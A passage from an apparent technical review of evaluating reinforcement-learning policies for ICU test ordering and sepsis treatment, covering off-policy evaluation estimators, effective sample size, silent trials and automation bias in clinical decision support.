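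A second check calculates regret, the difference between the best possible result under a given set of costs and the result of the policy's choice. The table below shows regret for the blood gas in the earlier example, with its information valued at 0.30 × $106.08, or about $32. The alternative costs are invented.

| Costs that might be correct | Net gain from ordering | Regret if ordered | Regret if skipped |
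|---|---|---|---|
| Price of $18.62 | +$13 | $0 | $13 |
| Price of $18.62, plus $20 for staff time and blood | −$7 | $7 | $0 |
| Price of $127.50 | −$96 | $96 | $0 |
| Price of $127.50, and a 1% chance that skipping causes a $50,000 harm | +$404 | $0 | $404 |

The largest regret is $96 for ordering the test and $404 for skipping it, so a cautious team would order it. That choice depends on the last row, and almost any test could be justified by assuming a large enough harm. Clinicians and managers should therefore agree on the list of plausible costs before they see the results.

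Finally, the team can search for orders that score well but that clinicians consider bad. ExOSITO's utility function is a sum over tests, so if the team ignores the propensity constraint, it can find the highest-scoring order for a past patient by deciding each test separately. Clinicians then compare that order with the one their colleagues placed, without knowing which is which. If they prefer the lower-scoring order, the utility function is at fault. The training is at fault if they approve of the highest-scoring order but the network recommends something else.

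The search should concentrate on rare, dangerous conditions and on cases where the two orders differ most in score. Murphy and Saenz list patterns to look for, including decisions made before the necessary findings are in, heavy use of a safe-looking middle option, and worse results in high-risk patients even though the average improves. An ordering policy would show the first pattern if it omitted lactate while the cause of a falling blood pressure was still unknown.

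### Constraints, separate objectives and learned objectives

A hard constraint forbids an action, whereas a penalty still lets the policy choose it when other rewards outweigh the penalty. The AI Clinician still made most of its hazardous choices after Festor and colleagues added a penalty. A few lines of code could impose a hard constraint on ExOSITO by adding any test that a rule requires, given the data available that morning.

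This would probably remove the savings. ExOSITO misses 0.67 rule-required tests per order in Boston. If these tests have an average price, adding them all would raise the cost from 0.66 to about 0.73, above the physicians' 0.67. In Bern, the cost would rise from 0.52 to about 0.57, above the physicians' 0.55. The true increase would be smaller, because some rules depend on the next day's values and can't be applied in time. A constraint also enforces a mistaken rule as strictly as a correct one, so it suits a short list of omissions that clinicians agree are unacceptable.

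Pareto methods keep the objectives separate. One order dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. These methods discard dominated orders and leave people to choose among the rest. The choice between ExOSITO with and without its propensity constraint is an example. In Boston, the unconstrained version costs about $15 more per order and misses 0.33 fewer rule-required tests, or about $45 for each miss avoided. In Bern, the figure is about $27. A clinical committee can more easily debate whether to pay that amount than what value to give β₁.

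At the bedside, though, software has to recommend one order, so it still has to make the trade-off. Cheng and colleagues required a test to look better on every objective but allowed some slack on cost. They set the slack so that the total number of recommendations roughly matched the number of orders clinicians had placed. Past practice therefore determined the amount of testing, and the reductions they reported are probably due in large part to their counting method.

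Their rule also lets any single objective block a test. If the organ failure component favours a lactate test but the treatment component doesn't, the policy omits it. Where omissions are the main danger, the policy should instead skip a test only when no safety objective favours it.

The third remedy is to learn the objective from clinicians' judgements. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read discharge summaries and score each patient's course from 1 (a rapid, possibly preventable death) to 5 (a good recovery). It then trained a reward function on pairs of patients, so that the patient with the higher score usually receives the higher total reward. On a sample of 150 summaries, the language model agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other (0.910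 and 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Tan and colleagues compared the resulting treatment policy with one trained on survival alone. Agreement with either policy was similarly associated with survival, but agreement with the new one was more strongly associated with days free of organ support and with lower drug and fluid doses. The pattern also held in an Amsterdam database, but the effects were smaller. As in the sedation study, these are associations, and the scores are confounded in the same way as mortality, because a patient who arrives very ill tends to get a low score whatever the staff do.

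Discharge summaries are less promising for test ordering. Clinicians write them after the outcome is known and seldom mention a test that nobody ordered, so an omission that went unnoticed at the bedside will usually be missing from the summary too. The ablation that replaced the rules with past orders suggests that copying those orders isn't a substitute. A hospital could instead show clinicians two possible orders for the same patient, ask which they prefer, and fit the weights to their answers. The pairs should include patients whose deterioration staff recognised late, and the clinicians should see only what was on record when the order was due.

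## Estimating a policy's value from past records

After checking the records, the forecasts and the objective, a team still needs to know whether patients would do better if clinicians followed the policy. Hospital records show the outcomes of the policy's recommendations only where clinicians placed the same orders. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate the policy's value from these incomplete records, either by giving extra weight to patients whose clinicians happened to do what the policy recommends or by fitting a model that predicts the outcomes of actions nobody took.

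A policy's value is the average total reward that patients would receive if staff always followed it. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) describes the problem of estimating this value for sepsis care, where a policy chooses fluids and vasopressors every four hours and the records show who died within 90 days. An ordering policy needs a different outcome, such as whether staff recognised a deterioration in time.

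### Giving more weight to patients who match

Let μ(a | x) be the probability that clinicians take action *a* for a patient with record *x*, and π(a | x) the probability that the policy does. The weight of a stay multiplies the ratio of the two over every decision in it:

w = [π(a₁ | x₁) / μ(a₁ | x₁)] × [π(a₂ | x₂) / μ(a₂ | x₂)] × …

If *G* is the total reward in a stay, importance sampling estimates the policy's value from *n* stays as:

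V = (1/n) Σ wG

An action that the policy favours but clinicians seldom took gets a large weight, because the records contain too few examples of it. The estimate is right on average if μ is correct, there is overlap, and no hidden confounder influenced the clinicians' choices. It can still be far off in any one dataset, because a few stays with very large weights can dominate the sum.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight instead of the number of stays:

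V = Σ wG / Σ w

A weighted importance sampling estimate can't fall outside the range of rewards in the records, and it usually varies less than an ordinary importance sampling estimate. It is biased, but the bias shrinks as the number of stays grows. If one stay has nearly all the weight, the estimate is close to that patient's outcome.

Both versions need μ, which the team has to estimate from the same records. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) fits a model that imitates clinicians, then mixes in 5% uniformly random actions. The mixing keeps every denominator from getting close to zero, but it deliberately adds a small error to the estimate of μ.

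### A week of matching orders

ExOSITO recommends one fixed order for each patient, so π is 1 for that order and 0 for all others. A stay has a weight above zero only if clinicians placed exactly the recommended order every day.

Suppose a policy chooses among ten tests on each day of a seven-day stay, and clinicians match its full order on 30% of days, independently. Even clinicians who agreed with the policy on each test 89% of the time, again independently, would match the full order on only 31% of days. The probability of matching on all seven days is 0.3⁷, or about two stays in 10,000. If one of those two patients died, the weighted estimate of mortality would be 50%. In a set of 10,000 stays, there is an 11% chance that none match, which would leave the weighted estimate undefined.

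Real matches wouldn't be independent, because clinicians probably agree with the policy day after day for stable patients and much less often for unstable ones. More stays would therefore match than the calculation suggests, but few of them would involve the patients most at risk from an omission.

A team can use more of its past records by narrowing the question. If the policy decided only whether to order lactate and clinicians ordered everything else as before, 89% daily agreement would give a seven-day match in 44% of stays. Evaluating one day at a time would also help, and it matches how Ji and colleagues set up their problem. But a one-day evaluation can't detect harm that builds up over several days, as in the INR loop, and a one-test evaluation can't detect harm from dropping two tests together.

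### Effective sample size

Effective sample size measures how far the weights concentrate on a few patients:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

With 100 equally weighted patients, the effective sample size is 100. If one patient has a weight of 100 and the other 99 each have a weight of 1, it is 199² divided by 10,099, or about 3.9.

The effective sample size gives a rough idea of an estimate's precision. With mortality around 15% and an effective sample size of 50, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. Rare harms require a much larger sample, because even if none of 50 patients suffers a harmful omission, the true rate could still be as high as 6%. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* sets a minimum effective sample size of 10% of the patients in the dataset, but that is only 50 in a test set of 500, so a team should also state the absolute number.

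The effective sample size can also be high when the records contain no evidence about the policy for some patients. Suppose clinicians always did what the policy recommends for 500 patients and never did for another 500. The weights are 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, so the effective sample size is 500, or 50% of the total, but the weighted estimate describes only the first group. The average weight shows the problem, since it should be close to 1 and here it is 0.5. Users cannot make this check if their software reports only normalised weights.

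### Predicting the outcomes instead

Fitted Q evaluation avoids weights. It estimates Q(x, a), the total reward to expect if a patient with record *x* receives action *a* now and the policy's actions from then on. The analyst starts with a rough guess and repeatedly refits the model to this target:

Q(x, a) ← r + γ Σ π(a′ | x′) Q(x′, a′)

Here *r* is the reward that followed the action, *x′* is the patient's next recorded state, and the sum covers every action *a′* available in that state. The discount γ, often 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. When the values converge, the analyst averages Q over the policy's actions at the start of each stay.

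The method learns from every stay, so its estimate is stable even when clinicians rarely matched the policy. This stability can be misleading because the method assumes that the model can represent the true values and that the records cover the policy's actions. For an action nobody took in similar patients, Q is an extrapolation, and the usual confidence interval doesn't include the extrapolation error. Another approach fits a model of how patients change from one step to the next and simulates the policy inside it. That model also extrapolates, and its errors accumulate over the simulated stay.

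Fitted Q evaluation is separate from the value that a learning algorithm calculates for its own policy during training. That built-in value tends to be too high because the algorithm favors actions whose values it has overestimated. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* found that the built-in values were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q evaluation in about 450 training runs on Korean stroke records. It also cites earlier work by Tang and Wiens in which fitted Q evaluation ranked policies far more accurately than the built-in values did.

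### Combining weights and predictions

Doubly robust estimation starts with the predicted value and uses the weighted patients to correct it. For a single decision the formula is:

V = (1/n) Σ [ V̂(x) + w(r − Q̂(x, a)) ]

The estimate has two parts. The first, V̂(x), is the predicted reward under the policy, and the second corrects for prediction errors among patients who received the policy's action. For longer stays, the correction applies at every step. With enough data and overlap, the estimate is right if either the outcome model or the estimated probabilities of the clinicians' actions are right.

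In a hypothetical set of 1,000 similar patients, clinicians omitted a repeat lactate test for 100, of whom 95 had no late-recognised deterioration. The policy would omit the test for all 1,000, and an outcome model wrongly predicts that 99% would then have no such deterioration.

| Estimator | Clinicians' omission rate correctly estimated at 10% | Rate wrongly estimated at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 95% | 47.5% |
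| Weighted importance sampling | 95% | 95% |
| Outcome model alone | 99% | 99% |
| Doubly robust | 95% | 97% |

The correction removes all of the model's error with the right omission rate, but only half of it with the wrong one. If the outcome model had predicted 95%, the doubly robust estimate would have been 95% in both columns. Weighted importance sampling is unaffected by the wrong rate only because the error is the same for all 1,000 patients and cancels out, which wouldn't happen in a mixed group.

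All four estimates would be too optimistic if clinicians had skipped the test for patients who looked well. The doubly robust estimate can also fall outside the range of possible values, because a very large weight can multiply a small prediction error.

### Effective sample sizes of 3,168 and 1.9

Two recent studies show how much depends on the type of policy under evaluation. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe a procedure called PROP-RL in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*. They applied it to a daily yes-or-no decision about giving a diuretic (a drug that removes excess fluid) to hospital patients who needed oxygen. They trained the policy on 29,765 admissions to a Michigan hospital from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 6,805 from 2019.

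PROP-RL sorts patients into 60 states. In 36 of them the choice of action made little difference to the predicted outcome, so the policy leaves the decision to clinicians. In 22 it recommends what most clinicians already did, and in two it recommends the drug although only about a third of patients received it. Overall, it changes the decision on about 7% of patient-days.

| Patients | Effective sample size | Estimated mortality, clinicians | Estimated mortality, policy |
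|---|---|---|---|
| All test admissions (6,805) | 3,168 | 6.2% | 5.7% |
| Admissions that included either of the two disputed states (2,152) | 550 | 3.8% | 2.2% |

Lee and colleagues also tested their method on the clinicians' own decisions, and its mortality estimate of 6.2% matched the recorded rate. The effective sample sizes are large enough to take the results seriously, although the interval for the overall reduction just includes zero (−0.03 to 1.05 percentage points). The second row is more striking but harder to interpret. Patients in the two disputed states had signs of mild kidney impairment, so clinicians may have withheld the drug for reasons that the 60 states don't capture.

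The result also depended on choices the researchers made before the evaluation. When they used a single random split of the data and a single definition of the states, the worst resulting policy had an estimated mortality of 7.5%, higher than the clinicians'. When they no longer let the policies defer to clinicians, none reached an effective sample size of 10%.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a policy that chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. A language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes eight doses, and a second model selects the one with the best predicted outcome. The researchers tested the policy on the records of 500 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, scoring survival as +1 and death as −1 and slightly discounting later outcomes.

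| Policy | Doubly robust value | Fitted Q value | Effective sample size (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, as estimated by a model | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 |
| The new policy | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 |
| A network trained to copy clinicians | −0.481 | 0.583 | 2.5 |
| Always the dose with the highest predicted value | 0.931 | 0.684 | 1.1 |
| Random doses | −1.498 | 0.395 | 1.0 |

The learned policy's estimated improvement over clinicians is 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300), but one patient accounts for two thirds of the final weight. The clinicians' effective sample size of 500 is not evidence that this estimate is reliable, because comparing a policy with itself gives every patient a weight of 1.

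The network that copies clinicians is a useful control, because its value should be close to theirs. The fitted Q estimate is close, but the doubly robust estimate is far lower, with an interval from −0.819 to 0.896, because small differences between the network and the estimated clinician policy multiplied over the stay. The estimate for random doses is below −1, the lowest possible true value.

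Pei and colleagues warn against reading the values as changes in mortality, and a rough conversion supports them. Stays in the test set averaged nearly ten steps, so the discounted value would be only about 0.92 even if everyone survived. A value of 0.881 would mean that around 2% of patients died, compared with the actual 15.2%. A better choice of fluids and vasopressors is very unlikely to prevent most deaths from sepsis.

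In the paper's favour, fitted Q evaluation also ranks the new policy above clinicians, and removing a cap on extreme ratios hardly changed the doubly robust estimate. But fitted Q evaluation and the doubly robust method use the same outcome predictions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Their estimates of the clinicians' value also differ by 0.10, nearly half the claimed improvement.

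A larger dataset doesn't solve the problem if one action is rare. The stroke study had 44,894 patients, but its effective sample size was 0.21% of that, or about 94. Fitted Q evaluation gave the study's policy an advantage of 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), a trivial effect equal to roughly 0.06 of a point on a disability scale from 0 to 6. The reward was also flawed because it partly reflected patients' condition on arrival. After the study removed the part that this condition could predict, the advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer significant.

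### What an overlap constraint guarantees

Developers can raise the effective sample size by keeping a policy close to clinical practice. PROP-RL does this by deferring to clinicians, and ExOSITO does it by requiring each order's estimated propensity to exceed a threshold.

A threshold limits the weight for one decision but not for a whole stay. If every recommended order had at least a 5% chance of coming from a clinician, one day's ratio could be as high as 20. The daily ratios multiply, so over seven days the weight could reach 20⁷, or about 1.3 billion. ExOSITO's propensity model also produces a density, which indicates how typical an order is, rather than the probability the weight formula requires.

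The guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of μ. Suppose an ICU has 1,000 patients on ventilators, 800 whose lungs are stable and 200 whose lungs are getting worse. Clinicians omit the blood gas test for a quarter of the stable patients and for none of the worsening ones. A propensity model that can't distinguish the two groups estimates a 20% chance of omission for everyone, so a policy that omits the test for all 1,000 patients passes a 5% threshold.

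The usual diagnostics also show no problem. Each of the 200 patients without a blood gas gets a weight of 5, the average weight is 1, and the effective sample size is 200. But all 200 had steady lungs, so the records contain no evidence about omitting the test in patients whose lungs were not steady. To catch this, the team should compare predicted and actual omission rates within groups that clinicians consider different. This works only if the records show which group each patient belongs to.

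Pei and colleagues also note that limiting the ratios against a fitted model of clinicians doesn't guarantee that the records cover the actions. In a second test, on 571 patients in a Beijing ICU, they blended each policy with the estimated clinician policy until the weights met set limits. The new policy's advantage shrank to 0.058, with an interval that included zero. Random dosing, blended in the same way, scored 0.330, the same as clinicians, because the blending that limited the weights also made the policies hard to tell apart.

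A blended score also measures a policy that nobody would use, because no hospital plans to choose at random between its clinicians and its software. PROP-RL's deferral is better in this respect, because a hospital could deploy the policy as the researchers evaluated it.

### ExOSITO's substitute for off-policy evaluation

Ji and colleagues give two reasons for not using off-policy evaluation. Their data contain no true measure of how useful a test order was, and clinicians' past orders don't cover the full range of possible orders. Both reasons are sound, but the second contradicts their earlier assumption that every possible order has some minimum propensity for every patient.

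They instead score the policy on held-out patients with the utility function they used to train it. This function is a formula that they can calculate for any order, including one that no clinician ever placed, so the calculation doesn't depend on overlap. It is uncertain whether the formula measures anything that matters to patients, and scoring the policy with the same formula can't reduce that uncertainty.

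Testing a policy on held-out patients protects against memorised training data, but not against a wrong price, a poor forecast or a rule that never fires, because the same error appears in both training and the score.

The comparison with physicians is circular in another way, because their own orders define the maximum set. If they had ordered all ten tests for every patient every day, the measure would have shown no missed or unnecessary tests. Only the cost term would have reflected the excessive testing that ExOSITO is meant to reduce.

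ExOSITO and the physicians scored about the same on the mortality-based measure, which ExOSITO wasn't trained on. On MIMIC-IV, ExOSITO scored 0.98 and the physicians 0.99. On the Swiss data, ExOSITO scored 1.05 and the physicians 1.03.

A team could run a better check without weights. It would count how many of the tests that clinicians ordered but the policy would have omitted had a dangerous result or led to a change in treatment within a few hours. It would then repeat the count for ordered tests chosen at random, with the same number of each type. If the policy's omissions are no safer than the random ones, it has no skill in choosing what to omit. The check covers only tests that clinicians ordered, so it can't evaluate tests the policy would add.

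### Evaluating a policy by hiding results

A policy that mostly removes tests has an advantage over one that changes doses. If clinicians ordered everything that the policy wants and more, the analyst can hide the additional results. *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* uses this idea. For a policy that makes a fixed choice, the weight of a patient who had all the policy's tests is:

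w = 1 / P(staff measured all the policy's tests | data available for every patient)

Patients missing even one of these tests have a weight of 0. The clinicians' order no longer has to match the policy's exactly. If it includes all the policy's tests on 70% of days, and each day is independent, the chance that it does so seven days in a row is 8%, compared with 0.02% in the earlier example. The published method treats a patient's measurements as fixed, so it doesn't yet cover a week in which results change.

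The method also assumes that measuring something affects neither the patient's other measurements nor the outcome, which is untrue whenever a result leads to treatment. The estimate therefore shows how well a set of tests would predict a condition such as sepsis. It doesn't show what would happen to patients whose clinicians never saw the hidden results. The method also requires results to be missing at random, which they often aren't in clinical practice.

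The researchers calculated reference values from a full dataset of ICU records of patients at risk of sepsis, then tried to recover them from samples of 500 to 1,500. Correcting for sparse data brought the estimates closer to the reference values but didn't improve the ranking of policies. They suggest the corrections were too imprecise to change the order. A hospital choosing between two ordering policies would therefore gain little from the correction at present.

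### Rejecting a policy and approving one

Sceptics hold that no value calculated from old records can justify using a policy on patients, and good evidence supports them. *Position* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The ranking of policies changed with the evaluation method and with how the researchers framed the problem, and random treatment beat the learned policies under some combinations of the two. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* found overlapping intervals for three learning methods, so its estimates couldn't establish which was best.

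An estimate can also favour the more dangerous policy, as it did when Ren and Liao compared MedDT with a competing policy. In Frost and colleagues' diabetes simulator, the estimate was far too high.

Supporters of retrospective evaluation mostly defend it only as a filter. Lee and colleagues, for example, describe it as a preliminary step for finding promising policies before anyone pays for a prospective study. A test that is too unreliable for approving policies may still be good enough for rejecting them, because wrongly rejecting a good policy delays developers, while wrongly approving a bad one can injure patients.

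That argument holds only if the estimate is informative. In Pei and colleagues' study, a filter based on the doubly robust value would have rejected the network that copies clinicians, only because two or three patients had nearly all the weight. When the effective sample size is that small, a hospital can't evaluate the policy from the records. It should narrow the policy, for instance by limiting it to one test or making it defer more often, and evaluate it again.

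If the effective sample size is adequate, a poor result is a good reason not to run a trial, whether the policy does no better than a trivial rule or does worse in patients with kidney failure. A good result justifies prospective testing, but not acting on the policy's advice. ExOSITO can't be evaluated this way yet because nobody has defined an outcome for judging its orders.

### A minimum report

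*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* proposes six checks: fitted Q evaluation, effective sample size, sensitivity to hidden confounders, removal of baseline prognosis from the reward, confirmation by methods other than reinforcement learning, and stability across subgroups. The checklist comes from a single registry, and nobody has validated it elsewhere. It also omits simple baselines and chart review, which need few resources and are easy to understand.

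Luo (2025), in *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, recommends comparing learned policies with supervised models and simple rules, and examining subgroups separately. Luo also uses naive policies to choose the evaluation method. If an estimator gives a high score to an obviously bad policy, such as random dosing, the team shouldn't trust the score it gives the learned policy.

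A hospital should expect at least the following from anyone who reports a policy's value:

| Item | What to report | When to stop or redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Several estimators | Weighted importance sampling, fitted Q and doubly robust values, for both the policy and clinicians | They disagree on whether the policy is better, or give clinicians a value far from their recorded results |
| Effective sample size | The number of patients, the percentage, the average weight before normalising, and the largest share held by one patient | The expected number of harmful events is too small to count, or one patient dominates |
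| Simple baselines | Random orders, all ten tests, yesterday's order repeated, the written rules applied to that morning's data, and a model that copies clinicians | A baseline does as well as the policy, or the copy scores far from clinicians |
| Subgroups | Value and effective sample size for each group at particular risk, such as patients in shock or with kidney failure | The policy does worse than clinicians in a group, or has too little evidence there |
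| Disagreements | Clinicians' reading of cases where the policy and the original order differ | Reviewers find omissions that would have delayed treatment |

The team should agree on the limits in the last column before it sees any results. For the chart review, it should read a random sample of disagreements and the charts of the patients with the largest weights, because those patients affect the estimate most. In Pei and colleagues' study, one patient accounted for two thirds of the total weight.

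## Silent trials and tests with clinicians

Past records can't show whether live data will reach a policy on time or how clinicians will respond to its advice. A hospital can check the timing without risk to patients in a silent trial, by running the policy on current patients and hiding its recommendations from the staff who treat them. It has to test clinicians' responses separately because they don't see the advice during a silent trial.

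### Running a silent trial

In a silent trial, a frozen system runs on live data in the place where the hospital intends to use it, and clinicians can't see its output. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe software that three institutions have used to run such trials for a model that reads pathology slides. For an ordering policy such as ExOSITO, a trial would have six steps:

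1. Freeze the policy. The team fixes the networks, the cut-off of 0.5, the unit conversions and the averages that fill gaps. If anyone changes one of these, the count of patient-days starts again.
2. Connect the live data feeds that the policy would use in practice, and run it at the same time each day, such as 07:30, before the ward round.
3. Hide the output from everyone who treats the patients, including researchers who also work shifts in the unit.
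4. Log every run, with the inputs exactly as they stood at that moment, the forecast, the ten recommendations and the software version.
5. Ask clinicians to review cases in which the policy and the actual order differ.
6. Apply the criteria for passing and stopping that the team wrote down before the trial began.

The log has to include failures. Campanella and colleagues' software records a failed result when a run crashes, and gives each combination of slide and model version its own key so that it doesn't process the same slide twice. An ordering policy needs a stricter rule about retries, because a patient's record, unlike a slide, changes every hour. If the 07:30 run fails and the software tries again at 11:00, the second run can use results that nobody had at the ward round. The team should count that day as a failure, even if the later recommendation was good.

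The sample should include some cases in which the policy and the clinicians agreed, as in the chart review described earlier. Reviewers should use the record as it stood at 07:30 to judge each omission before looking at any result. Otherwise, hindsight will make abnormal values seem predictable.

*Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* proposes testing a system that advises on ventilated patients by having clinicians try to distinguish its recommendations from treatments that human clinicians gave. This test could expose absurd advice, but a policy that had learned clinicians' bad habits would pass.

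The criteria might look like this. The numbers are invented, and each hospital would need to choose its own.

| Measure | Pass | Stop and investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation ready before the ward round | At least 99% of patient-days | Below 95% in any week |
| Laboratory results missing from the policy's input although clinicians could see them | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | Any feed silent for more than two hours without an error message |
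| Share of patients for whom the policy orders each test | Within the range that clinicians predicted | Changes by a third from one month to the next |
| Omissions that reviewers judge would have delayed urgent treatment | None in the planned number of patient-days | One |

Even though the policy can't yet hurt anyone in a silent trial, the team should stop the trial if the data feed breaks, because patient-days collected with a broken feed are wasted. The team also needs a rule for when a reviewer notices that a current patient needs a test nobody has ordered. The reviewer should tell the ward, and the team should record that the trial was not silent for that patient.

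### What silent trials find and miss

*AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. The model performed worse in a silent trial, where the children's ages, the proportion of left and right kidneys and the image format all differed from the training data. The paper adds that the developers could have saved time by comparing the training and trial populations beforehand.

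*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022), which reports that trial, also acknowledges a weakness in its outcome measure. The researchers counted a kidney as blocked if the child had surgery, but the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon and the family. A trial of an ordering policy has the same weakness if the team treats whatever clinicians ordered as correct.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues, 2026) screened 891 articles published between 2015 and 2025 and found 75 that described a silent evaluation. Nearly all 75 reported technical measures such as AUROC and the share of alerts that were correct. Far fewer checked the outputs against the patients' actual clinical state at the time, and those that did varied greatly in thoroughness. The articles also included relatively little about how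 people would use the system or about involving those it would affect.

The review found no formal guidelines for silent trials in healthcare. According to mivision, an Australian eye-care magazine, an international group called Project CANAIRI is writing some, and its leader wants silent trials to become mandatory. This requirement would achieve little if hospitals could meet it by reporting an AUROC alone.

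Checking outputs against the truth is often slow, but a silent trial is also a good way to measure the workload a system would create, which depends on the local patients. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, ran a commercial system silently on 13,802 chest X-rays in Greater Manchester over two months to decide which of its findings should send an X-ray to the front of the queue. Using all 41 shortlisted findings would have moved 37.9% of X-rays forward, and a set of 32 that clinicians chose would have moved 21.6%.

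Two months was too short to learn which patients had cancer, so Bramley and colleagues assumed that 1% did and took the system's sensitivity from 1,282 earlier patients with cancers visible on X-ray. They calculated that 99.95% of the patients whose X-rays were not moved forward would be free of such cancers. This high figure mostly reflects the assumed 1%, since a system that flagged nobody would score 99%.

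A silent trial of an ordering policy would get most of its results within hours. It can reveal that lactate values arrive after the ward round, that one ward's blood gas machine isn't connected, or that the policy's orders drift as patients change. But clinicians continue to order tests as usual, so the policy still receives results that might be missing if they followed its advice. The INR loop described earlier therefore can't develop. The trial also can't show what happens to a patient when a test isn't done, or whether a clinician would have overruled the advice.

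### The AI Clinician in UK intensive care

*AI Clinician XP1*, the official UK summary of an Imperial College London study, describes a plan to bring the AI Clinician into patient care in stages. The software would first be tested in simulation, then run in "shadow mode" (a silent trial) in two National Health Service trusts. Clinicians would then see its recommendations, and larger trials would follow. The study received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022.

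*Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, a trial registry entry from Imperial College London, describes a silent stage with 15 planned patients. The protocol lists four ICUs, and the aim is to confirm that the software works reliably in real time. Fifteen patients may be enough to find a broken connection, but they are far too few to show that dangerous advice is rare.

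The next stage, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, would run the software on bedside computers in four ICUs, with a combined total of 64 patients and doctors. According to its registry entry, the silent stage has already been done by showing batches of patient data to off-duty ICU clinicians. This is a sensible way to judge the advice, but it can't show whether the advice would have reached the bedside in time.

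The two stages also include different patients. The silent study required an ICU stay of more than 24 hours, while the bedside study requires patients to be within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis. The software could therefore be live when it is first used on some of the patients who deteriorate fastest. Both studies exclude patients who are not for full active care, which sensibly avoids the comfort-care problem but leaves the hospital to make sure the software never advises on them.

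As of December 2026, Imperial College London doesn't appear to have published results from either study. One copy of the registry still lists the silent study as enrolling and the bedside study as not yet enrolling. Imperial's record for the bedside study was last updated in February 2023 and gives a planned completion date of June 2023. Studies also stall for lack of money or staff, so the missing results aren't evidence that the software failed. But they leave one of the best-known treatment policies in intensive care without published evidence from live use, eight years after its developers first described it.

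### How many patient-days without harm

Suppose a team observes *n* patient-days and finds no harmful omission. If the true rate is *p* and the days are independent, the probability of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 300 clean patient-days, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 clean patient-days. If the team finds one harmful omission, it needs about 4,700 patient-days in total, and if it finds two, about 6,300.

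An ICU with 16 occupied beds produces 3,000 patient-days in about six months. Three things make the real requirement larger.

Days from the same patient are not independent. If the policy handles a patient with liver disease safely on Monday, it will probably do so on Tuesday too, so Tuesday adds less evidence than a new patient would. A common approximation multiplies the required number by:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

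Here *m* is the average number of days per patient and ρ is the correlation between a patient's days, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With five days per patient and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 2.2, so the team needs 6,600 patient-days, or nearly 14 months in the same unit. If each patient's days were identical, it would need 3,000 patients. Kwong and colleagues treated repeated scans of the same child as independent, and a team running an ordering trial could easily make the same mistake.

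Reviewers also miss some harmful omissions. If they recognise only 80%, the requirement rises from 3,000 to 3,750. Days on which the policy and the clinicians both omitted a test add little evidence.

The bound also describes only the average patient. If 5% of the 3,000 patient-days involve patients in shock, the team has only 150 such days, and the upper bound for those patients is 2%. If reviewers found no dangerous advice for any of the AI Clinician's 15 patients, the upper bound on the share who received it would still be about 18%.

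A team can make the question easier, although reviewing more carefully doesn't change this arithmetic. It could run the silent trial in several hospitals, or concentrate on patients who are in shock or bleeding. It could also limit the policy to omissions that would rarely matter, such as a second creatine kinase test in a stable patient, so that a looser bound is acceptable.

### Why advice not to test is hard to check

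Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice without checking it properly. A clinician may act on wrong advice, or may miss a problem because the computer didn't flag it. Alert fatigue is the opposite problem, in which clinicians who have seen many unhelpful messages dismiss new ones without reading them.

ExOSITO, a test-ordering policy, makes ten recommendations per patient per day, or 160 a day in a unit with 16 patients. If many of its suggested extra tests look pointless, clinicians may stop reading the recommendations. They may also stop thinking about the tests it leaves out if its "do not order" advice usually looks right.

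Wrong advice about a drug dose tends to be easier to notice than wrong advice to skip a test. If a vasopressor dose is too high, the patient's blood pressure rises within minutes and the alarm sounds. When a clinician accepts wrong advice to skip a lactate test, nothing on the screen changes. Most skipped tests would have been normal, so the patient usually does well and the clinician's trust in the advice grows. If a patient deteriorates, the clinician can easily attribute it to the illness.

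The SmartAlert tool advises against repeating blood counts that it predicts will be stable, so its predictions can be checked only when staff repeat the test anyway. *Impact of a Machine Learning-Driven Smartalert on Repetitive Inpatient Lab Ordering* reports that, among patients retested within 28 hours, 87% of the tool's predictions of a stable count were right. Within that period, 66% of patients had another blood count after silent alerts, compared with 49% after displayed alerts, so displaying the advice left fewer results for checking the predictions.

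The study displayed 213 alerts, and the difference between 66% and 49% suggests that they prevented about 36 tests. Even if none of the 36 omissions harmed anyone, the upper bound on the rate of harm would be about 8% per omitted test. A trial of many thousands of patients can therefore provide very little evidence about the omissions it was meant to test.

When clinicians dismissed the alert, the reason they gave most often was medical necessity. Others mentioned an upcoming procedure, a drug that affects blood counts, or symptoms they were watching. The model may never receive some of this information, which is a good reason to let clinicians overrule it.

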